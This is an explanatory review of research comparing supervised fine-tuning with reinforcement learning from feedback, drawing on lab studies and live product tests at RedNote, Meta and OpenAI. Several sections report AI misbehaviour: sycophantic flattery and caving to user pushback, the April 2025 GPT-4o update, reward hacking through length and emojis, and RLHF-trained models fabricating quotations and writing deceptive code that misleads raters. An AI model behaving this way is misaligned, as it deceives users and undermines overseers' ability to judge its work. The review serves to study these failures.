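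Shi and colleagues compared the models internally with a sparse crosscoder. It describes the activity inside several models with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature belongs mainly to one model if the crosscoder uses it mostly to reconstruct that model's activity. Supervised training quickly added many features that the base model lacked and suppressed others, and the new features then stayed largely the same. Reinforcement learning made fewer and milder changes, and the most distinctive features kept changing through most of training.

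The researchers then looked at questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement learning model got right. They found a small set of features, 50 in one model and 16 in the other, that were more active in the reinforcement learning model on every task. Switching these features off made the reinforcement learning models fail on 14% to 46% of those questions, and strengthening them in the base models corrected 13% to 56% of the wrong answers.

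These numbers exaggerate the effect because the researchers chose only questions that the trained model had answered correctly and the base model had answered wrongly. Any interference could only lower the trained model's score, and any change could only raise the base model's. On a multiple-choice test, even random changes turn some wrong answers into right ones. The same features also had effects in the expected direction on two tests that the researchers hadn't used to choose them, which is better evidence that the features matter generally.

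### Training length, data and model size

Several later studies attribute much of this contrast to how researchers did the supervised training. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes it to unvarying prompts. If every training example states the same rules in the same words, the model can learn to answer without using them, and it fails when they change. Varying the prompts and adding worked reasoning made supervised training match or beat reinforcement learning, although the study covered only two tasks and two models.

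A theoretical result in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) also supports this. Hou, Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, supervised training generalizes to new problems if the methods needed to solve them appear often enough in the examples. Reinforcement learning has the advantage of exploring and learning a more balanced mix of methods on its own.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, give the most thorough rebuttal. They trained base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long chains of reasoning written by Qwen3-32B and checked for correct answers. After one pass through the examples, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was much better at mathematics but worse at following instructions and answering open-ended questions. Stopping there would have suggested that supervised training doesn't generalize,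 but after eight passes the model was better than the base model at all three.

With the number of updates held equal, training eight times on 2,500 examples gave better results on nearly every test than training once on 20,000. OpenAI had also trained InstructGPT's supervised baseline on its demonstrations 16 times.

The results also depended on the base model's ability. The 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved little or got worse on every test. The small model kept writing long responses, apparently because it had copied the length of the reasoning without learning how to use that reasoning.

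*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reinforcement learning benefits from ignoring some of its data. The study used GRPO, with eight responses to each prompt, on models that answer questions about images. If all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, each response's reward equals the average, so each has a weight of zero. The model therefore learns only from problems it sometimes solves.

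Supervised training gives the hardest examples at least as much influence as the rest, and Lu and colleagues found that those examples caused the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on photographs and tested it on other kinds of images, such as drawings of the same objects. Training only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts raised its accuracy on photographs by 7 points but lowered its accuracy on artistic images by 14.

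They then removed these problems, which were 13.5% of the training images, and repeated the supervised training. Supervised training without the hard problems averaged 62.1% accuracy on four unfamiliar datasets, compared with 59.5% for GRPO and 57.6% for ordinary supervised training. The datasets covered both this task and one that involved locating objects. GRPO still scored higher on some individual tests, but most of its advantage seems to come from its choice of examples, which developers can copy without reinforcement learning.

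### From right answers to helpful ones

Most of these studies use scores that are always correct. In the card game, for example, a program can check an answer under any set of rules. RLHF instead relies on a learned reward model, which may fail on unfamiliar text, as it did with OpenAI's over-optimized summaries. Evidence that reinforcement learning generalizes when the scores are correct therefore doesn't establish that it will do so with a reward model.

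With a reward model, the filtering that Lu and colleagues describe would also rarely skip a prompt, because scores for open-ended responses are almost never exactly equal. If three responses score 1.99, 2.00 and 2.01, GRPO divides the differences by their spread and gives the responses the same weights as if they had scored 1, 2 and 3. It would therefore learn from trivial differences between equally good responses.

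Findings about what models lose in supervised training probably apply to helpfulness too, because an assistant that loses general knowledge is less helpful whatever it was being trained to do. The same is probably true of findings about badly chosen examples, and Ren and colleagues measured the effects of such examples on tests close to everyday helpfulness. The table shows results for the 14-billion-parameter model after training on four sets of about 20,000 examples. The last column is the average score that a separate reward model gave the trained model's answers to open-ended AlpacaEval questions.

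| Training examples | MATH500 | IFEval | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 64.2% | 0.53 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 95.1% | 68.9% | 1.42 |
| The same, without the reasoning | 82.4% | 71.7% | 2.11 |
| The same questions, with human-written solutions | 74.8% | 52.8% | −0.45 |
| A number puzzle with long reasoning | 91.5% | 61.3% | 1.36 |

Long reasoning helped most with mathematics, but models trained on examples without it did better on both tests of general helpfulness. Improving at reasoning is therefore partly separate from becoming more helpful, even in the same model on the same questions. Models trained on long reasoning were also much more likely to comply with harmful requests, often after writing that the information was for educational purposes.

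Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same base model and questions with the same number of updates. Supervised training did better on all five reasoning tests, but the results on general abilities were mixed. They don't conclude that supervised training is better overall, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and GRPO depends heavily on the design of the reward.

The human-written solutions were often short and skipped steps, and training on them made the model worse at everything in the table. The answers that helped most with open-ended questions were about mathematics, but an assistant had written them. The base model probably learned some of that assistant's style of explanation, along with any effects of the assistant's preference training.

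## Results from products in use

Most raters in the earlier experiments judged replies to other people's requests, whereas users of a product know what they wanted, and the company can see what they do next. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to two versions of the product and compares their behaviour. The two groups are alike on average, so any gap in behaviour too large to be chance must come from the difference between the versions. But users' behaviour is only indirect evidence that an answer helped them.

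### A live test in RedNote's search

RedNote, a Chinese social platform also called Xiaohongshu, has an AI search feature that writes answers based on users' posts, web pages and other sources. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model for this feature, SearchLLM, with reinforcement learning. They tested it against the supervised model already in service, so their results are unusually direct evidence of what reinforcement learning adds to next-token prediction in a real product.

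The reward has two layers. The first contains requirements, such as making no unsupported claims, avoiding contradictions and declining to answer when there is no evidence. The second contains qualities that an answer can trade against one another, such as giving the main point first, covering several angles and not repeating itself. Each criterion gets a score between 0 and 1, and the total is

reward = B × U

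where U is a weighted average of the second layer and B is a geometric mean of the first. Before taking that mean, the researchers replace each score s with (s + 0.01)/1.01, so that a single zero doesn't wipe out the whole reward.

Multiplying the scores penalizes a serious fault more than averaging them would, but less than the researchers' term "hard constraints" suggests. The first layer has nine criteria. An answer that completely fails one and passes the other eight has a B of about 0.60, compared with 0.89 for an ordinary average. A fluent answer with one serious fault could therefore keep 60% of its reward.

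Simple rules check format and length, and DeepSeek-R1 judges everything else. RedNote calibrated these judgements against those of expert annotators, so the "searcher preferences" in the title are experts' views of what searchers need. The reward system's choice between two answers matched the experts' choice about 86% of the time. RedNote then trained the model with GRPO on 500,000 logged queries, including some that had led to complaints.

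For the live test, RedNote randomly assigned users to groups by user ID, gave each group 10% of the traffic and ran the versions over the same period.

| Measure | Definition | Change from the supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid consumption rate | Sessions with more than 5 seconds on the answer | +1.03% |
| Re-search rate | Reworded searches straight after seeing the answer | −2.81% |
| Skip rate | Sessions in which the user scrolls past within 1.5 seconds | Marked reduction |
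| Bad case rate | Answers with serious faults, estimated by a daily human audit | Remained minimal |

These are relative changes. If 60 of every 100 sessions had counted as valid consumption before, the new figure would be about 60.6. If 20 of every 100 searches had led to a reworded one, it would be about 19.4. The improvements are statistically significant. Their size isn't comparable with the much larger 73% win rate of InstructGPT over its supervised baseline, because a win rate counts how often one answer is better, even if only slightly, and most people would spend five seconds on either answer.

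Wu and colleagues infer from the fall in repeated searches that more answers met the user's need the first time. This is plausible, but repeated searches only reflect errors that users notice, as two of the paper's examples show. In January 2026, someone asked when they could listen to a song for free, and the supervised model recommended its radio premiere, which had aired the previous August. That user would probably have searched again. Another user asked about bumps on a succulent's leaves. The supervised model correctly named the disease, anthracnose, but called it bacterial instead of fungal and recommended antibiotics, which wouldn't work. A user who believed this answer would have read for more than five seconds and had no reason to search again.

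The live result also doesn't show that reinforcement learning was necessary. Offline, the researchers compared several ways of using scores, all starting from the same supervised model. These are average scores from the reward system itself:

| Training after the supervised stage | Avoiding hallucination | Handling evidence | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.918 | 0.581 | 0.794 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.926 | 0.588 | 0.895 |
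| DPO | 0.951 | 0.612 | 0.861 |
| GRPO, scores added together | 0.971 | 0.586 | 0.860 |
| GRPO, layers multiplied | 0.984 | 0.709 | 0.910 |

Rejection sampling, which is next-token prediction on selected answers, produced most of the gain in usability. How the scores were combined affected evidence handling more than switching to GRPO did. The last model had an advantage here because it was trained on the same reward used to grade it, but experts also preferred its answers when they compared responses to 1,000 queries without knowing which model wrote them.

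The underlying Qwen3 model was already an instruction-tuned assistant before RedNote's supervised training. The live test therefore measures the benefit of adding RedNote's reward to a capable assistant, and the gain over a model trained only by next-token prediction might differ.

### Other products and unpublished tests

*Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) reports a larger effect in a test on query suggestions, the follow-up searches that a product offers its users. Supervised fine-tuning on user interactions raised the click-through rate by 27% over a prompted model, and GRPO raised it by 43.5%, which is 13% above the supervised version (p = 0.006). A refined version of GRPO that assigned credit to each suggestion separately raised it by 48%. Supervised training produced more than half of the total gain.

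Preference training doesn't always help. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) reports how accurately a model predicted the next action in a support workflow. Accuracy was 76.0% after supervised training, but fell to 70.0% when the developers added DPO and to 68.7% with APO, a related method. The test was offline and had a correct action for each case. Supervised training directly raises the probability of that action, so preference training probably had little to add.

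*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a ten-week experiment in 2024 in which Meta randomly gave Facebook advertisers one of two models for writing ads. One model learned from the past performance of ads through reinforcement learning, and the other learned to imitate curated examples. Because the models differed in training data as well as method, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The main measure was click-through rate, which matters to advertisers but is weak evidence of whether the people who clicked were better off.

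Outsiders also can't tell how many tests go unpublished. If a company tests 40 updates that make no difference, using the usual 5% significance threshold, on average one will look significantly better by chance and one significantly worse. The company has little reason to publish the 39 results that don't show an improvement. Published results are therefore good evidence that scores can improve a product, but weak evidence of how often they do.

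### Meta's social characters

Meta has published a longer record, including a failure. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted people to enjoy talking to these characters and to come back, so the results concern engagement more than help with tasks.

For each version, the team collected recent conversations, updated the reward models, trained a new chat model and tested it on users. It trained the chat model with supervised fine-tuning, partly on high-scoring responses, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The main reward came from a model of annotators' preferences between responses. Other models predicted user behaviour, such as whether someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs up.

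Nie and colleagues trust the annotators' preferences more because they can control which comparisons go into the data. For example, they filter out pairs that differ greatly in length or number of emojis. User behaviour remained noisy even after extensive filtering, and they found specific biases in it:

- Users often ignore a useful clarifying question and give the thumbs up to the final answer, so a model of thumbs-ups favours long answers over questions.
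- Thumbs-ups cluster at the end of conversations, where people exchange thanks and compliments, so the model learns to favour flattery.
- Some activities, such as romantic role-play, attract a different share of positive reactions from others, so the model can predict reactions by recognising the activity without judging the response.

They eventually used only two behaviour models, one for continuing and one for thumbs-ups, and only to help rank responses for supervised training. They considered these models unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

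Meta tested each new version for seven days, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. Engagement breadth measures how regularly people used the characters, and depth measures how much they did so, counting only people who used them at all. Of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024, seven did better than the version they replaced. These are three of the results:

| Version | Breadth | Depth |
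|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

A version could raise depth just by driving away casual users, because depth is averaged over the users who remain. But breadth also rose for versions 11 and 14, so losing casual users probably doesn't explain their gains in depth.

Version 12 is a real-world case of over-optimization. The reward model trained on user traffic scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50–65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Emoji use also rose sharply. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two models' win rates, as a warning.

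Reward models also went out of date quickly. On live conversations collected after their training, they predicted annotators' choices 50–55% of the time, which is close to chance. Their accuracy recovered when the team added the new data to their training set. Anthropic's weekly retraining in 2022 addressed the same problem.

### What reinforcement learning contributed at Meta

The gains between versions don't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, because the data, the supervised stage and the product changed too. Letting users ask for pictures raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9. In version 10, the characters began offering pictures unprompted, and breadth rose by another 2.1%, along with other improvements. Each version was also compared with the previous one, so both generally included reinforcement learning.

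Two of Meta's tests changed only the reinforcement learning stage. In one, the team trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. Training on the recent prompts raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6% relative to the older ones, which fits the laboratory evidence that feedback helps most on text close to what the model currently produces. In the other test, the team replaced a DPO loss on newly generated responses with GRPO, which raised breadth by 1.52%. Neither test included a model without reinforcement learning, so Nie and colleagues show that the details of reinforcement learning matter but not how much it adds to supervised training.

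The gains in engagement came with losses elsewhere. Version 7 scored 50.5% on the MATH mathematics benchmark, while Meta's general assistant of the same size scored 68.0%. However, violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, which the users who wrote those instructions would presumably welcome.

A cleaner experiment at Meta changed only the weight of a single reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a response with a heart emoji. They combined it with existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, then gave users at random one of three models that were otherwise trained identically:

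| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions |
|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

Users left a heart on about one message in 1,000, so a 28% rise means roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages. As the weight increased over the same range, scores from the helpfulness reward model fell further, and safety scores also fell. The most visible change was a more "positive and bubbly" tone. When Han and colleagues optimized too strongly for the reward, the model began ending messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

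New users who gave more hearts were somewhat more likely to return the following week, even after adjusting for how much they had used the chatbot on their first day. This correlation doesn't show that training a model to collect hearts makes people return, let alone that it helps them. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can change what real users do, and that it can improve the measure it rewards while an annotator-based measure of helpfulness gets worse.

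### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o had a similar problem, and OpenAI released it to all ChatGPT users, who then numbered 500 million a week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, the memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial separately. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

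Adding a reward based on ratings can favor flattery even when the main reward doesn't change. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the ratings model scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the total reward is a weighted average of the two, the flattering reply gets the higher total once the ratings have more than a third of the weight.

Before release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and nobody specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It released the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, and later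 called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and later said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good.

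This is OpenAI's explanation of its own mistake, and the company did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up data to see whether the flattery disappeared, so the case doesn't show how much that data contributed. It also doesn't support returning to next-token prediction alone, because OpenAI's standard training already included reinforcement learning, with a different mix of rewards. It does show that a favourable A/B test can miss a serious fault when it measures whether people like the answers. Research on sycophancy examines this problem more directly.

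### Complaints that AI judges miss

User feedback can still be useful. OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users who write complaints often say what. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (September 2026) tested how useful such complaints are by asking models to revise faulty answers with and without feedback on the fault. They planted some of the faults, such as a reversed condition in a computer program, and had a model write the feedback. The other faults came from real conversations in which the user had objected to an answer.

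They then picked the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault, and asked a strong AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare the two revisions. The last column shows how often the judge chose the fixed revision rather than the other one or a tie.

| Faults and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the only fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
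| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted, Qwen3 8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real, Qwen3 8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped in every case, but the judge often failed to detect the improvement. It could still detect isolated faults. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed it an original answer beside a copy with one planted fault, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. It was less reliable when comparing two rewritten answers that differed in many ways. The revising model made more style changes when it had no feedback, and the judge seems to have favoured those changes.

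Even feedback about as limited as a thumbs-down was useful. In a smaller test, telling the model only that its answer was wrong raised Qwen's success rate from 49% to 60% and Gemini's from 86% to 90%.

The results on planted faults are more reliable than those on real conversations. An AI judge that had seen the feedback decided whether each fault was fixed. Its decisions agreed closely with human checks for planted faults (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), but only weakly for real ones (0.24). Real complaints also need sorting, because only 48% of them applied to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest reflected personal wishes, such as when someone asked for a pasta recipe and later explained that it had to be vegan.

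Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave models the feedback while the models were revising an answer, rather than training on it, but they expect the finding to carry over to training. If it does, a product that relies on an AI judge for its reward may fail to reinforce the corrections its users asked for. RedNote's training targeted known weaknesses by including queries that had drawn complaints, but the judge still decided which new answers were better.

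## Whether responses that people prefer are more helpful

Most of the evidence so far, from the Reddit summaries to RedNote's search answers, relies on approval, as shown by a rater's choice, an AI judge's imitation of a rater, or a user staying on the page. Approval is a good guide to helpfulness when people can tell which answer serves them better, but not when they prefer a response because it is long or agreeable, when it persuades them to make a mistake, or when its benefit comes after the rating. A rater's slight preference for long answers does little harm in a single comparison, but training on thousands of such choices can make the model habitually write long answers.

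### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gained in RLHF comes from longer answers. They trained seven-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, the Stack Exchange set uses votes on technical answers, and RLCD contains conversations in which a model was told to write the worse response.

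Researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared supervised and RLHF answers within each band, so any remaining gain could not come from length. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length and was highest at a chosen target length.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
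| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over supervised model: PPO with reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over supervised model: PPO with length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over supervised model: longest of eight supervised answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The Stack Exchange answers were already close to the length limit, which left less room for this kind of gain.

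The AI judges that chose the winners may favour long answers, but that can't explain everything. On WebGPT, the longest of eight supervised answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while answers from the model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the text sensible, so the model could only lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive. Some of the extra length probably did help. More worryingly, a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons did no better than a formula that counts tokens.

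The WebGPT reward model correctly predicted 61.5% of held-out comparisons. When the researchers balanced its training data to remove the advantage of longer answers, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. A version trained with data augmentation was 62.5% accurate, and the correlation between its scores and answer length was 0.35, down from 0.72. So reward models can rely less on length, though none of the remedies that Singhal and colleagues tried worked in every setting.

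Rankings of finished models can correct for length by adding it to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(q_A − q_B + γ(length_A − length_B))

Here q is quality apart from length, and γ is how strongly judges respond to length. Length control estimates both from the comparisons, then sets the length difference to zero. Style control adds similar terms for headings, lists and bold text. The AlpacaEval benchmark has a length-controlled version, and Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models, has a style-controlled one.

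Preference training usually keeps an advantage after such corrections. OpenAI's length correction lowered the result for its larger summary model from 70% to 65%, which is equivalent to reducing a score gap of 0.85 by 0.23. The RLSR gains on AlpacaEval already accounted for length, but RLSR rewarded similarity to demonstrations, so those gains don't measure what human preferences add to a current assistant. The correction is also crude, because it removes credit for useful extra facts along with credit for padding, and it misses any stylistic advantage that nobody thought to correct for.

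### Agreement

Sycophancy is harder to detect than length, because agreeing with a user is often correct. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then apologised and switched to India.

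To test whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and the researchers used logistic regression to predict the raters' choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful responses, which conflicts with favouring responses that match the user's beliefs only when the user is wrong.

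Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test whether people and reward models favor agreement over correction. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions it favored agreement 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

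This was a severe test because the researchers had selected each agreeable response from 4,096 attempts and the crowdworkers could not look anything up. But it was also lenient because the workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, and someone who does may find agreement more appealing.

Optimizing for the reward model's score had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during its reinforcement learning, Claude 2 came to repeat such mistakes more often, and its feedback on users' work depended more on whether they said they liked it. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so Sharma and colleagues think pretraining and supervised fine-tuning contribute too.

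Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, studied 13 checkpoints from five families of open models. Base models largely did not abandon a stated answer when the user objected, but every checkpoint with further training, including supervised fine-tuning, did. Dropping preference training would therefore probably not remove the problem.

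For some time, researchers measured sycophancy mainly by studying models' responses. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) objected that this work did not evaluate how people perceive sycophancy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) summarises several later experiments on how sycophancy affects users. People who talked to a sycophantic assistant about a personal conflict were more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Sycophantic political conversations made attitudes more extreme, and sycophantic help with a technical task made it harder for novices to correct their misconceptions.

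Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One had no special instructions, one put accuracy first, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. On questions where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. Without pressure, all four did about equally well on a test of general knowledge.

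The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one version, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary version, perhaps because the ordinary version was already agreeable. In a separate study, 198 people used one of the four versions to revise emails, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

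The policy questions had no agreed answer and the researchers measured accuracy separately, so these participants were not choosing false answers over true ones. The instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so a warmer assistant might correct people without losing their approval. Still, a reward based on these ratings would have favoured the less reliable versions.

### Persuasion

More seriously, RLHF might make wrong answers harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

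The researchers started from supervised models with seven billion parameters and trained them with PPO. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena users' choices and one on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question. For programming, they imitated hurried raters by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

| | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
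|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Raters' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only problems that both models got wrong. Guessing between two options would produce an error rate of 50%, so the readers in the middle column did worse than chance.

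The raters spent at least as long as before, but the trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. The model that answered reading questions supported wrong answers with consistent arguments and made-up quotations or statistics. Faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test a student wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

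Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, which they estimate left 86–88% of questions unanswerable, and it left the passage out of the reward model's input. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

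They repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the newer Llama 3.1, gave both models the full passage and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they kept the new model but cut the passage again, accuracy barely improved, so most of the gain came from access to the full passage.

The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that many developers cut long texts, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time can't check long articles either. The second point has some merit, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,750 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at a normal speed, and their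 raters had three minutes. But the original paper presented its setup as standard practice, and a developer would normally try to give the model the text it had to answer questions about.

Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three settings and used no human raters, so they did not test the finding that people accepted more wrong answers. They found milder cuts in the programming task and would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect there. The two sets of results are compatible if RLHF rewards persuasion mainly when the scorer cannot check the answer. That would make the problem worse on difficult work, where checking takes longest.

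### Pushing a score too far

Even if raters were always right, a reward model would only approximate their judgement. OpenAI's summary experiment had already shown that optimizing against a reward model for too long makes responses worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this happens.

Measuring it with people would have taken too many judgements, so they used InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for people and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained smaller reward models. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score followed these curves:

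best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Both curves rise and then fall. For reinforcement learning, setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the true score would be:

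| Distance d | 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8 | 12.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1 | 6.25 | 20 | 64 | 149 |
| True score | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.79 | 1.35 | 0 |

The smaller reward model's score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress even as the larger model's score fell back to zero.

Random error explains part of the gap between the two scores. Suppose a reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores two points higher is then only one point better on average, because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. Noise of this kind slows the improvement but never reverses it.

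The true score can fall only if its relationship with the reward model's score changes. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may give higher scores to longer answers without limit. At first, training makes short answers more complete, and both scores rise. Later, it produces answers longer than any in the comparisons, and the extra words lower the true score while still raising the reward model's score.

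Larger reward models and more data each reduced this effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models learned almost nothing. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. However, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit formula for the effect of data size.

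DPO has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits win rates from DPO and similar methods, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what they want. Their "true" score is a model of raters' choices. If those choices are flawed, real helpfulness could start to fall while approval is still rising.

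### Benefits that come later

Sometimes people can judge a response accurately and still undervalue it, because the effort comes before the benefit. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers reported such a case in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues). They asked 297 people to write two workplace briefs with GPT-5.3. For the first brief, 153 randomly chosen participants used a version that had them answer questions about the intended reader, the goal and the structure before it wrote a draft. The other 144 used an ordinary chat window beside an editable document, as everyone did for the second brief.

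| | With questions | Ordinary version | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of first brief (1–4) | – | – | +0.089 |
| Quality of second brief (1–4) | – | – | +0.070 |
| Rated helpfulness (1–5) | – | – | −0.34 |
| Mental workload (1–10) | 4.71 | 3.96 | +0.75 |
| Minutes on first brief | 27.8 | 16.4 | – |

The improvement in the first brief was 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen brief from the group with questions would score higher than one from the other group about 58% of the time. An AI judge graded the briefs with their formatting removed. Human raters who scored 107 formatted briefs found a larger difference of 0.44 points, though the briefs from the group with questions also had more headings.

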